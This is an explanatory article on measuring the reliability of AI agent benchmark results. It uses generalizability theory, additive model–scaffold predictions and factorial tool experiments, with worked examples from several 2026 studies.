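This sum excludes prompt difficulty and rater leniency because everyone answers the same prompts and faces the same raters. A harsh rater lowers all the marks without changing their order. But a harsh rater does matter if Smith wants to know whether a person meets a fixed standard. Adding the effects of prompt difficulty and rater leniency raises the error variance to 0.12 and lowers the reliability to 0.68. By this measure, scores are never more reliable than rankings and are usually less reliable.

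The variances also show where to spend money. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan uses data from a science assessment in California, in which students did five practical tasks and three raters marked each one. The person–task interaction was larger than the variance between students (0.493 against 0.298), and the person–rater interaction was zero. Five tasks and three raters, or 15 marks per student, gave a ranking reliability of 0.73. Ten tasks and one rater would give 0.82 with only 10 marks per student.

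### Where the variation in agent scores comes from

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to AI agents, with models replacing the students, tasks replacing the prompts, and scaffolds replacing the raters. The main data are 29,923 runs from Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks that range from web navigation to airline customer service. Because each run either passes or fails, the analysis adds up effects in log-odds. It produces a range of plausible values for each variance, and the table shows each one's average share of the total.

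| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 29.9% |
| Tasks within a benchmark | 29.7% |
| Remainder, including rerun noise | 16.8% |
| Task–scaffold interaction | 5.5% |
| Scaffolds | 4.0% |
| Task–model interaction | 4.0% |
| Models | 3.2% |
| Benchmark–scaffold interaction | 3.1% |
| Benchmark–model–scaffold interaction | 1.6% |
| Benchmark–model interaction | 1.5% |
| Model–scaffold interaction | 0.8% |

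About 60% of the variation arises because some benchmarks and tasks are harder than others. That affects scores but not the order of models that attempt the same tasks. The model–scaffold interaction accounts for only 0.8%, but this matters for ranking models because the differences between models that a ranking is meant to capture account for only 3.2%.

The balance between model effects and model–scaffold interaction also differs between benchmarks. On CORE-Bench Hard, models account for 11.3% of the variance and the interaction for 1.6%. On Online Mind2Web, the figures are 0.9% and 2.9%, so differences between models depend more on the scaffold than they hold across scaffolds. This fits the split between Claude and OpenAI models that Kapoor and colleagues saw there.

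Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. Across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that this task-by-task variation is larger between scaffolds than between models. The pattern is reversed on SWE-bench Verified Mini, the coding benchmark in the leaderboard data, where the task–scaffold interaction is 2.6% of the variance and the task–model interaction is 5.9%, compared with 16.3% and 2.3% on Online Mind2Web. The coding result agrees reasonably well with Liu and Han, who found that changing the scaffold flipped no more coding results than a rerun did.

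Scaffolds can explain little of the overall variance in scores and still have large effects on particular models, as in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance. One scaffold splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, that scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to guide a decision.

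### When a second scaffold is worth more than a thousand tasks

For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula Hardy and colleagues use is

R = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s)).

Here M is the variance between models, MT the model–task interaction, MS the model–scaffold interaction and E the remainder. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds, and every model attempts every task in every scaffold. R is the share of the variation in the models' relative scores that would persist with new tasks and new scaffolds of the same general kind.

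Extra tasks shrink MT/t and E/(t × s), but they have no effect on MS/s. With unlimited tasks, the formula becomes

R = M / (M + MS/s),

and this is a ceiling that only more scaffolds can raise.

Take some invented variances in log-odds: M = 0.5, MT = 1, MS = 0.5 and E = 3.3. An evaluator who has run 100 tasks in one scaffold gets

R = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033) = 0.48.

The table compares this with some other designs.

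| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.48 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 1,100 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.73 |

A thousand extra tasks add 0.02, while a second scaffold adds 0.16 with a tenth as many extra runs. Running half the original number of tasks in both scaffolds is also a clear improvement and needs no extra runs, although setting up the second scaffold takes work.

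If a test has one scaffold and t tasks, adding a second scaffold helps more than adding any number of tasks when MS is greater than (2 × MT + E)/t. With 100 tasks and the variances above, this threshold is 0.053, about a tenth of the variance between models. With 10 tasks it is 0.53, and adding tasks would be slightly better. It is therefore usually better to add tasks first when a test is small, and to add a scaffold when a large test has only one.

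System claims follow a different formula. If the aim is to rank complete systems, the differences between scaffolds are part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and they move from the error to the signal:

R = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E)/t),

where S is the variance between scaffolds and ST the task–scaffold interaction. All the error now shrinks as tasks increase. With S = 0.3 and ST = 1 added to the invented figures, 100 tasks give a reliability of 0.96. The same 100 tasks in one scaffold rank models with a reliability of 0.48.

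### Results on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast in the real data. These are the middle values of their estimates:

| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
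| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across the benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the model figures by at most 0.097, which is the gain on τ-bench Airline. The two benchmarks with the most tasks, USACO with 307 and Online Mind2Web with 300, are in the lower half by reliability for ranking models, while CORE-Bench Hard, with 45 tasks, has the highest.

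The published variance shares reproduce the model figures only when s, the number of scaffolds, is 1, so the figures appear to describe rankings made in a single scaffold. If that is right, adding a second scaffold would raise the Online Mind2Web figure from 0.15 to about 0.26, while using an unlimited number of tasks would add 0.005. The ranking would still be poor at 0.26, and a good one would require many scaffolds.

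Reliability depends on how large the error is relative to the differences between the models in the test, so even a good benchmark can have low reliability when the models are close in ability. In the invented example, raising the variance between models from 0.5 to 2 lifts the reliability of 100 tasks in one scaffold from 0.48 to 0.79, although the errors stay the same size. An evaluator who cares about one model's score should therefore also look at the error in points.

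Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks match between two scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). Both intervals are wide. On Online Mind2Web, the ranking in one scaffold could be anything from useless to moderately useful for predicting the ranking in another.

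High agreement on the order of models does not guarantee reliable scores. CORE-Bench Hard has the best agreement of the nine benchmarks, yet switching to Claude Code there raised Opus 4.5's score sharply and lowered Opus 4.1's. The 34 models vary widely in ability, so a few such changes leave most of the order intact. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with score reliability close to zero on several. They conclude that these data cannot support reliable absolute scores.

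That conclusion applies to scores meant to hold for new tasks as well as new scaffolds. Someone who wants to predict a result on the same tasks in another scaffold can treat the tasks as fixed, which removes their difficulty as a source of error, but the prediction then covers only those tasks.

Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helps support a claim about many kinds of work. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability of a model ranking rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The method has some outside support. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of the models' general ability with rankings on four other benchmarks. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with those rankings (1 means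 the same order and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.46 for plain average scores. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the advantage on any single benchmark could be due to chance.

### How far the scaffolds represent future ones

These results come from only 13 scaffolds. Each benchmark has two or three, and 11 of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Many models ran in just one of the scaffolds available. USACO has 13 models and 14 model–scaffold pairings, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and on SWE-bench Verified Mini only two did. Estimates of the model–scaffold interaction on those two benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the statistical method's starting assumptions. The sharp contrast between ranking systems and ranking models is more trustworthy than any single figure in the table because it appears on all nine benchmarks, though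 it is modest on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode.

The data contain few repeated runs of the same configuration on the same task. The analysis therefore cannot separate random variation between runs from cases where one model in one scaffold happens to suit one task. This makes little difference for rankings, because both count as error.

The formula also treats scaffolds as random draws from a population, and the ceiling applies to new scaffolds only if they come from that population. The leaderboard's scaffolds were not drawn at random, since on most of the benchmarks researchers compared a general-purpose scaffold with one or two built for that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues accept that their results carry over to new scaffolds only as far as the tested ones represent them. A scaffold that manages context in a way none of the tested ones did, or that is tuned to a particular model, could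 produce a larger interaction than any in the data. This affects upper-limit claims most, because they depend on the best scaffold anyone will build, while these variances describe the typical spread.

The results are also averages over a population, whereas an evaluator often has one scaffold in mind. The variances can give a margin of error for that scaffold, but predicting its score with an untested model requires results from the same scaffold with other models.

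## Estimating an untested pairing of model and scaffold

When nobody has run a model in a particular scaffold, an evaluator may still have the model's scores in other scaffolds and other models' scores in that scaffold. The additive model uses both to estimate the missing score without any new runs. It adjusts the AI model's usual score by the amount the scaffold usually adds or subtracts.

### The calculation

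*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that anyone can use to try the method. They ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from conflicting emails, messages and saved web pages. Eleven models ran in all five. Each score is the pass rate over 900 runs, with three attempts at each task at each of three reasoning-effort levels.

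| Pass rate (%) | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.3 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 45.1 | 45.6 |
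| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 37.4 | 41.1 | 37.9 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 36.6 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 30.2 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.3 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.3 | 19.7 | 17.3 | 21.3 | 15.1 |

Suppose that the score for GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code is missing. The prediction takes four steps:

1. Average Astra's scores in the other four scaffolds. The result is 64.28%.
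2. Average the other ten models' scores in Claude Code. The result is 41.60%.
3. Average the same ten models' scores in the other four scaffolds. The result is 43.24%.
4. Subtract step 3 from step 2 to get the effect of Claude Code, −1.64 points, and add it to Astra's average: 64.28 − 1.64 = 62.64%.

Astra scored 55.4% in Claude Code, so the prediction of 62.6% is 7.2 points too high. Working in log-odds gives the same prediction.

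The same steps give a prediction of 61.58 − 2.67 = 58.91% for Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, which is 4.1 points below its actual score of 63.0%. The two predictions put Astra almost 4 points ahead of Fable in Claude Code, but Fable led by 7.6 points.

Written as a formula, the additive model is

predicted score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, measures both effects relative to the overall mean. When the table is missing only one score, the four steps give the same answer as fitting this formula to the remaining scores by least squares. If more scores are missing, the evaluator has to fit the formula by computer.

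### Hiding every score in turn

Two predictions are too few to judge a method. A fairer test is to predict each of the 55 scores from the other 54. A shortcut makes this possible without fitting the model 55 times.

The shortcut starts by fitting the additive model once, to the complete table. Astra's average over all five scaffolds is 62.5%, and Claude Code's average is 1.8 points below the overall mean, so the fitted score is 60.7%. The residual, the observed score minus the fitted one, is −5.3 points. This understates the true error because the observed 55.4% helped to pull the fitted score down. The additive model has 15 free numbers here, one fewer than 11 models plus 5 scaffolds, since raising every model by a point and lowering every scaffold by a point would change nothing. In a complete table of 55 scores, each score has a weight of 15/55 in its own fitted value. Therefore

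held-out error = residual / (1 − 15/55),

which for Astra gives −5.27 / 0.727 = −7.2 points, as before.

These errors can be judged against those of the simplest alternative method, which ignores the scaffold and predicts that a model will score its average from the other four scaffolds. The table gives the mean absolute error of both methods, in percentage points.

| Hidden scores | Additive model | Model's own average |
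|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pi | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Hermes | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Codex | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Code | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| All 55 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The additive model uses more information but does slightly worse. Its largest error is for Muse Wonder Full in Pi, where it predicts 44.9% and the actual score was 56.0%.

ShellBench is missing one pairing, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes, because Koc and colleagues would have had to modify the scaffold to run it. The additive prediction for this pairing is 40.2% and the model's average is 39.7%. An evaluator who needs an estimate could use either and should expect an error of about 3 points.

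### Why the scaffold effect did not help

The five scaffolds' averages differ little. Four are between 45.0% and 45.2%, and Claude Code's is 42.9%. Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation in the table to models, 0.36% to scaffolds and 4.0% to the interaction between them, which also includes noise. Adjusting for the scaffold can therefore correct only a very small part of the error, and estimating the adjustment from ten other models adds some error.

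Most of the interaction is probably real. The standard deviations that Koc and colleagues report for repeated attempts suggest that rerun noise makes up less than a fifth of it. A large part comes from Claude Code, where the five strongest models averaged 7.0 points lower than in the other scaffolds and the other six averaged 1.6 points higher. The average effect across all eleven models, about −2 points, is therefore a poor estimate for either group.

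An evaluator might therefore estimate the scaffold effect from similar models only. Based on only the other four strong models, the prediction for Astra in Claude Code drops to 57.7%, which is 2.3 points too high. But the prediction for Fable drops to 52.5%, which is 10.5 points too low, because Fable was the one strong model that did better in Claude Code than elsewhere. Across these five models, the mean error is 3.4 points for the additive model and 4.1 for the own-average method. So restricting the comparison to strong models helps on average, although the worst errors are still large. An evaluator who does this should choose the group before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a grouping that fits one known score.

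Relying on a single close relative is riskier, as two predictions for Claude Code on CORE-Bench show. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10.3 points lower in Claude Code than its average elsewhere, and applying the same drop to Astra predicts 54.0%, within 1.4 points of the actual score. The obvious relative for Muse Wonder Full is Muse Wonder 1.0, which scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, but applying that gain predicts 53.1%, which is 15 points too high.

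An evaluator could find the causes of some misses in the logs. In Claude Code, 18.9% of Muse Wonder Full's runs failed every criterion for their task, which Koc and colleagues count as leaving no files. If those runs had passed as often as the model's other runs, its score would have been about 47%, close to the additive prediction of 48.3%. Missing files do not explain the misses for Astra and Sol, which left no files in only about 1% of their Claude Code runs. All three OpenAI models made 144% to 184% more tool calls in Claude Code than on average, but the data do not show whether this lowered their scores.

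### When the scaffold effect is worth including

A complete table also shows whether the scaffold effect is worth including. Let S be the sum of squares for scaffolds, I the sum of squares for the interaction, and m the number of models. The own-average method misses both the scaffold effect and the interaction. The additive model misses only the interaction, but it magnifies that error because it has to estimate the scaffold effect from m − 1 models. Averaged over all the hidden scores, the additive model has the lower squared error when

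S / I > (2m − 1) / (m − 1)².

The threshold is 0.21 with 11 models, 0.56 with five models and 3 with two models. It does not depend on the number of scaffolds. On ShellBench, S/I is only 0.09, so the own-average method was bound to do better by this measure.

Two other studies published tables large enough for the same test. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, with partial credit for partly finished work. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks: TUA-Bench (general use of a terminal), ALE-CLI (professional work) and Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks). Applying the calculation to their tables gives these results, with mean absolute errors in points:

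| Benchmark | S/I | Threshold | Additive model | Model's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | 0.09 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Harness-Bench, without Qwen | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| TUA-Bench | 0.80 | 0.56 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| ALE-CLI | 1.19 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 7.6 | 6.2 |

The additive model does better on three of the five, in each case because a scaffold raised or lowered every model's score. On Harness-Bench, all nine models scored below their own averages in a scaffold called Nanobot, where the additive model's mean error is 1.9 points and the own-average method's is 3.8. On TUA-Bench, all five models scored above their averages in openJiuwen, and on ALE-CLI, every model scored below its average in DeepSeek Harness.

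The Harness-Bench row leaves out one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored between 58 and 65 in five of the scaffolds but 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose. The additive model predicts 57.5 for Qwen in Goose, almost 32 points too high. Including Qwen also makes the predictions for the other models in Goose too low, and the additive model's overall mean error rises to 3.4 points, close to the own-average method's 3.3. Yao and colleagues traced breakdowns in Qwen's runs to its choice of tools and its failure to resume work after regaining access. An evaluator who had not yet run Qwen in Goose could not have known to leave it out.

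Terminal-Bench 4 has the largest errors. Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% of the tasks in OpenHands and 30.2% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in Pi. Claude therefore led by 8 points in OpenHands but trailed by 30 in Pi. An additive model cannot predict this reversal because it ranks the models in the same order in every scaffold. If Claude's OpenHands score is hidden, the additive prediction is 31%, which is 26 points too low. Each score comes from a single scored run of 63 tasks, so chance explains some of the error, but the 38-point change in the gap between the models is too large for chance alone to explain.

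Li and colleagues read the logs and found how some of these interactions arise. Pi's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra avoids this problem by setting its own time limits on most of its commands in Pi. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. That rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. In both cases, a feature of the scaffold does harm only when the model has a particular habit, so results from models without the habit don't reveal the problem.

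Some interactions between model and scaffold carry over from one benchmark to another. Kimi K3 scored highest in openJiuwen on all three of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over its next-best scaffold. An evaluator who had seen this on two benchmarks could reasonably have expected Kimi to beat the additive prediction on the third. But for each of the other four models, the best scaffold was not the same on all three benchmarks.

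### Predicting task by task

The calculations so far need a table in which every configuration attempted the same tasks. Public leaderboards rarely provide one, because different teams submit different agents to different benchmarks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, handle this by predicting individual tasks. They use item response theory, the method behind tests such as the SAT, which gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In their version, an agent's ability is the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability:

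P = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty).

P is the probability that the agent completes the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns log-odds back into a probability. This is the additive model in log-odds, with a separate difficulty for every task. The evaluator predicts a benchmark score by averaging P over all the tasks.

In a fit to four coding benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33, and the scaffolds Terminus 2 and ForgeCode have abilities of −0.49 and 0.77. The average task on GSO, a benchmark about making programs faster, has a difficulty of 2.91. On such a task, Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2 has log-odds of success of 3.33 − 0.49 − 2.91 = −0.07, or a 48% chance. In ForgeCode, the chance rises to 77%. On SWE-bench Pro, where the average difficulty is 0.41, the same change of scaffold raises the chance on an average task only from 92% to 98%.

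Ge and colleagues tested the method on pairings missing from the fitting data, although the model and the scaffold each appeared there separately. They scored its predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| AUC on untested pairings | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
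|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty only | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model, scaffold and task | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Same type of model, fitted to all the data | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The first row gives every agent the same chance on a given task, equal to the share of other agents that solved it. The last row is a ceiling because its fit includes the results it predicts. The additive version comes close to that ceiling. But Ge and colleagues did not include a version that uses the model and the task and ignores the scaffold, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the scaffold's ability.

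### Why a high AUC can hide a poor score estimate

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose an agent has a true ability of 0 and attempts three tasks with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. Its chances of success are 88%, 50% and 12%, for an expected score of 50%. If the evaluator overestimates its ability by 0.79, the predicted chances become 94%, 69% and 23%, and the predicted score is 62%. All three predictions are too high, but their order is unchanged, so the AUC for this agent alone would not change. With many agents pooled, errors in ability do lower the AUC, but much of the AUC still comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

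Ge and colleagues' predictions for 30 untested pairings on SWE-bench Verified, made before running any tasks with the new pairing, had an average error of 0.79. An error of that size turns a 50% chance of success into about 69% or 31%. Running about ten randomly chosen tasks gives an equally accurate estimate, and Ge and colleagues use the prediction mainly as the starting point for a short adaptive test. The error is also large compared with the differences between scaffolds. In the four-benchmark fit, the abilities of the middle 42 of the 72 scaffolds span about 1.0.

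AUC is also a poor way to tell whether abilities combine by addition. Ge and colleagues compared ways of combining the two abilities in a test that hid individual results rather than whole pairings. Adding them gave an AUC of 0.939, and using only the higher of the two gave 0.937. Yet these formulas can make very different predictions about a new pairing. If the model's ability is 3 and the scaffold's is 1, improving the scaffold to 2 raises the sum by 1 but leaves the maximum unchanged. An AUC difference of 0.002 gives little reason to trust one formula over the other when predicting a particular score.

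Sparse data make the additive assumption hard to test. In the four-benchmark fit, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. When a scaffold has run with just one model, a high score could mean that the scaffold is good or that it suits that particular model, and the fit cannot distinguish between these explanations. Such a scaffold also cannot be included in the test of untested pairings, because hiding its only result removes it from the data. The good AUC figures therefore apply only to scaffolds that have run with at least two models.

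Ge and colleagues warn that the abilities of models and scaffolds may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. This concern already applies to some fine-tuned models. *DCAS* (2026) reports that every model fine-tuned in its experiments did worse in at least one scaffold outside its training.

### Scaffolds with no results

The additive model cannot predict scores for a scaffold that no one has run, because it treats each scaffold as a label and estimates the label's effect from existing scores. Ge and colleagues exclude such scaffolds from their tests and hope that later work will find measurable features of agents that predict their abilities.

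Without such features, the evaluator can use the model's average score in other scaffolds. This method uses no results from the target scaffold, so its errors on ShellBench show how well it would predict scores in a new one. The mean error ranges from 1.7 points for OpenClaw to 5.5 for Claude Code. These figures assume that the model has already run in four other scaffolds. With a score from only one, the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, rises from 4.0 points to 5.1. Five popular scaffolds are also a small sample that may understate the error for others. On Harness-Bench, the method would have overestimated Qwen's score in Goose by 31 points, because Qwen averaged 57.3 in the other six scaffolds.

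The additive model can't compare two scaffolds unless the test results connect them through shared models. Suppose Models A and B have run only in Scaffold 1, and Models C and D only in Scaffold 2, where the scores are higher. The data fit equally well whether Scaffold 2 is better or Models C and D are, so the additive model has no basis for predicting Model A's score in Scaffold 2. Software may still produce a prediction, but it will depend on the method's starting assumptions. Running Model C in Scaffold 1 would connect the two groups, but the estimated difference between the scaffolds would then depend entirely on Model C. Any interaction between Model C and either scaffold would affect every prediction of how a model tested in only one scaffold would score in the other. Running a second model in both scaffolds would at least show whether the difference is similar for that model.

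## Estimating an untested combination of tools

An agent runs in one scaffold at a time but can have many tools at once. With eight optional tools, there are 28 pairs that might interact and 56 groups of three. An additive model assumes that each tool adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else the agent has. That assumption is often wrong, sometimes in ways an evaluator can foresee.

### How tools interact

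Adding the gains from two tools can underestimate their combined effect when one tool supplies what the other needs. Suppose a task requires an agent to find a dataset and then analyse it. Without tools, the agent finds the dataset 20% of the time and then analyses it correctly 30% of the time, so it completes 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of tasks. A search engine alone raises the rate of finding the dataset to 80%, for a pass rate of 24%. A code interpreter alone raises the rate of correct analysis to 90%, for a pass rate of 18%. The additive prediction for both tools is 24 + 18 − 6 = 36%, but the agent would complete 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Adding the gains in log-odds predicts 52%, which is still 20 percentage points too low.

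Tools can also substitute for each other. Suppose an agent finds the needed fact in 60% of tasks with only a search engine, in 60% with only a company database, and in none without either. Adding the two rates predicts an impossible 120% for both tools together. The true figure is 84% if the tools fail independently, and 60% if they contain the same facts. Results for individual tasks show whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks with each tool. They don't set an upper limit on the combined score, because the agent can solve some tasks only by using both tools together.

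A tool may duplicate what the model can do unaided. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that write code to crop, enlarge or measure images. Of the problems that the agents solved with tools, 93% and 96% were also solved by the same agent with tools forbidden or by a similar model trained without them. In cases where one of the agents, DeepEyesV2, called a tool, it was right and the tool-free agent wrong 9.3% of the time, and the reverse was true 9.4% of the time.

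The third kind of interaction is crowding, in which every tool adds a description to the prompt and another choice at each step. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 361 computer tasks, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. The agents could click and type on the screen or call tools that did several steps at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 7.4% of the tasks without tools and 20.5% when the scaffold offered only the tools for the application in use. When the scaffold offered all 158 tools, the score fell to 15.5%.

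Jia and colleagues attribute the 5-point fall to the long list of descriptions, which made the model less inclined to use tools. On tasks where a tool could save work, the share the agent solved with a tool dropped from 20.4% to 12.4%. Some of the fall may come from chance or the order of the list, since shuffling the descriptions in the shorter list raised the score to 22.7%. Crowding also depends on the scaffold, which can filter the tools before the model sees them. Liu and Han's comparison of Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent showed that a long prompt does not always hurt performance.

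As a rule, a tool helps only if it eases whatever currently limits success. In *Eta Given Delta*, Iskandar and Gamez (2026) gave two coding agents 25 tasks of diagnosing and repairing software faults. Besides their usual tools, the agents could read the software's logs, the developers' chat and the project's tickets.

| Tasks solved out of 25 | No extra tools | Logs | Logs, chat and tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
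| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The logs often contained the exact error, which the agents otherwise lacked. The chat and tickets contained developers' interpretations of the fault, and adding them did not raise either score. Gains of three and four tasks out of 25 could be due to chance, but Iskandar and Gamez had predicted the pattern from how engineers usually diagnose such faults. The agents reached all three extra tools through the command line, so removing it would have disabled them too.

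The factor limiting success changes as tools are added. In the dataset example, the search engine adds 18 points on its own and 54 once the agent has the code interpreter. The limiting factor also differs between models. At a limit of 15 steps, the tools in OSWorld-MCP added 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rarely succeeded by clicking and typing, and 5.1 for Claude 4 Sonnet, which already completed 30.2% of tasks that way. A tool's measured effect with one model is therefore weak evidence of its effect with another.

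### All eight combinations of three tools

A *full factorial experiment* tests every combination of its options. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran one with GPT-5.2 and three tools. The agent translated 400 mathematical statements from English into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. The tools were a smaller model trained to produce such translations, the Lean compiler (which reports errors in the code), and search functions for looking up names and definitions. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models judged that it meant the same as the original.

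| Other tools | Without the compiler | With the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Translator | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Translator and search | 36.00% | 60.50% |

The compiler is by far the most valuable tool, with a main effect of 32.3 points. Search has a main effect of 6.8 points, which is the average of its 12.4-point gain without the compiler and its 1.2-point gain with it. The translator adds 3.9 points without the compiler and subtracts 2.0 with it.

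The likely reason is that the two tools substitute for each other. The compiler and most of the search functions use the same installed copy of Lean and its library, so a compiler error often reveals what a search would have found. When the agent had both, it searched more and compiled less, making 1,050 compiler calls across the 384 statements with complete logs, down from 1,496 with the compiler alone. Search saved some trial and error but hardly changed how many translations succeeded.

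Zhang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with all three tools, and each model faithfully translated about 65% of the statements. They take this as evidence that the compiler matters most regardless of the model. But they ran these two models only with no tools or with all three, so one cannot tell from the results which tool produced the gain, or whether the tools interact in the same way.

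### Which four tests to run

Suppose that an evaluator can afford only four of the eight tests and wants to predict the score with all three tools. The obvious plan is to test the agent with no tools and then with each tool alone. Let b be the expected score without tools, and let t, c and s be the gains from the translator, compiler and search. If the gains simply add up, the expected score with all three is b + t + c + s. The three single-tool scores sum to 3b + t + c + s, which has two b's too many, so

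prediction = T + C + S − 2N,

where T, C and S are the measured scores with each tool alone and N is the score with none.

Each measured score contains some random error. Suppose that these errors are independent and have the same variance, σ². Multiplying a score by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so the variance of the prediction is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 2²)σ² = 7σ².

The alternative is to test the agent with no tools and with each *pair* of tools. Each tool appears in two of the three pairs, so the pair scores sum to 3b + 2(t + c + s). Subtracting the no-tools score leaves 2b + 2(t + c + s), twice the quantity wanted. Therefore

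prediction = (TC + TS + CS − N) / 2,

where TC is the score with the translator and compiler, and so on. Each of the four scores now has a weight of ½ or −½, and the variance is 4 × ¼ × σ² = σ². If each test has a standard error of 5 points, the prediction from single tools has a standard error of about 13 points and the prediction from pairs has one of 5.

Testing the tools in pairs also reduces the error from interactions. A pair's interaction is its score minus the score predicted from its two tools' separate gains. Let P be the sum of the three pairs' interactions. The score with all three tools includes all of P, but the single-tool tests include none of it, so a prediction from them misses by P. Each pair test includes one interaction, and the formula halves the sum of the three, so its prediction misses by P/2.

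With the Lean results, the two predictions are

- from single tools: 24.5 + 61.25 + 33 − 2 × 19.75 = 79.25%
- from pairs: (58.75 + 36 + 62 − 19.75) / 2 = 68.5%

The measured score was 60.5%, so the first prediction is 18.75 points too high and the second is 8 points too high. The pairwise interactions sum to −21.5 points, and a three-way interaction of +2.75 points brings both predictions slightly closer to the measured score. Making the predictions in log-odds results in 81% and 70%, which are no closer.

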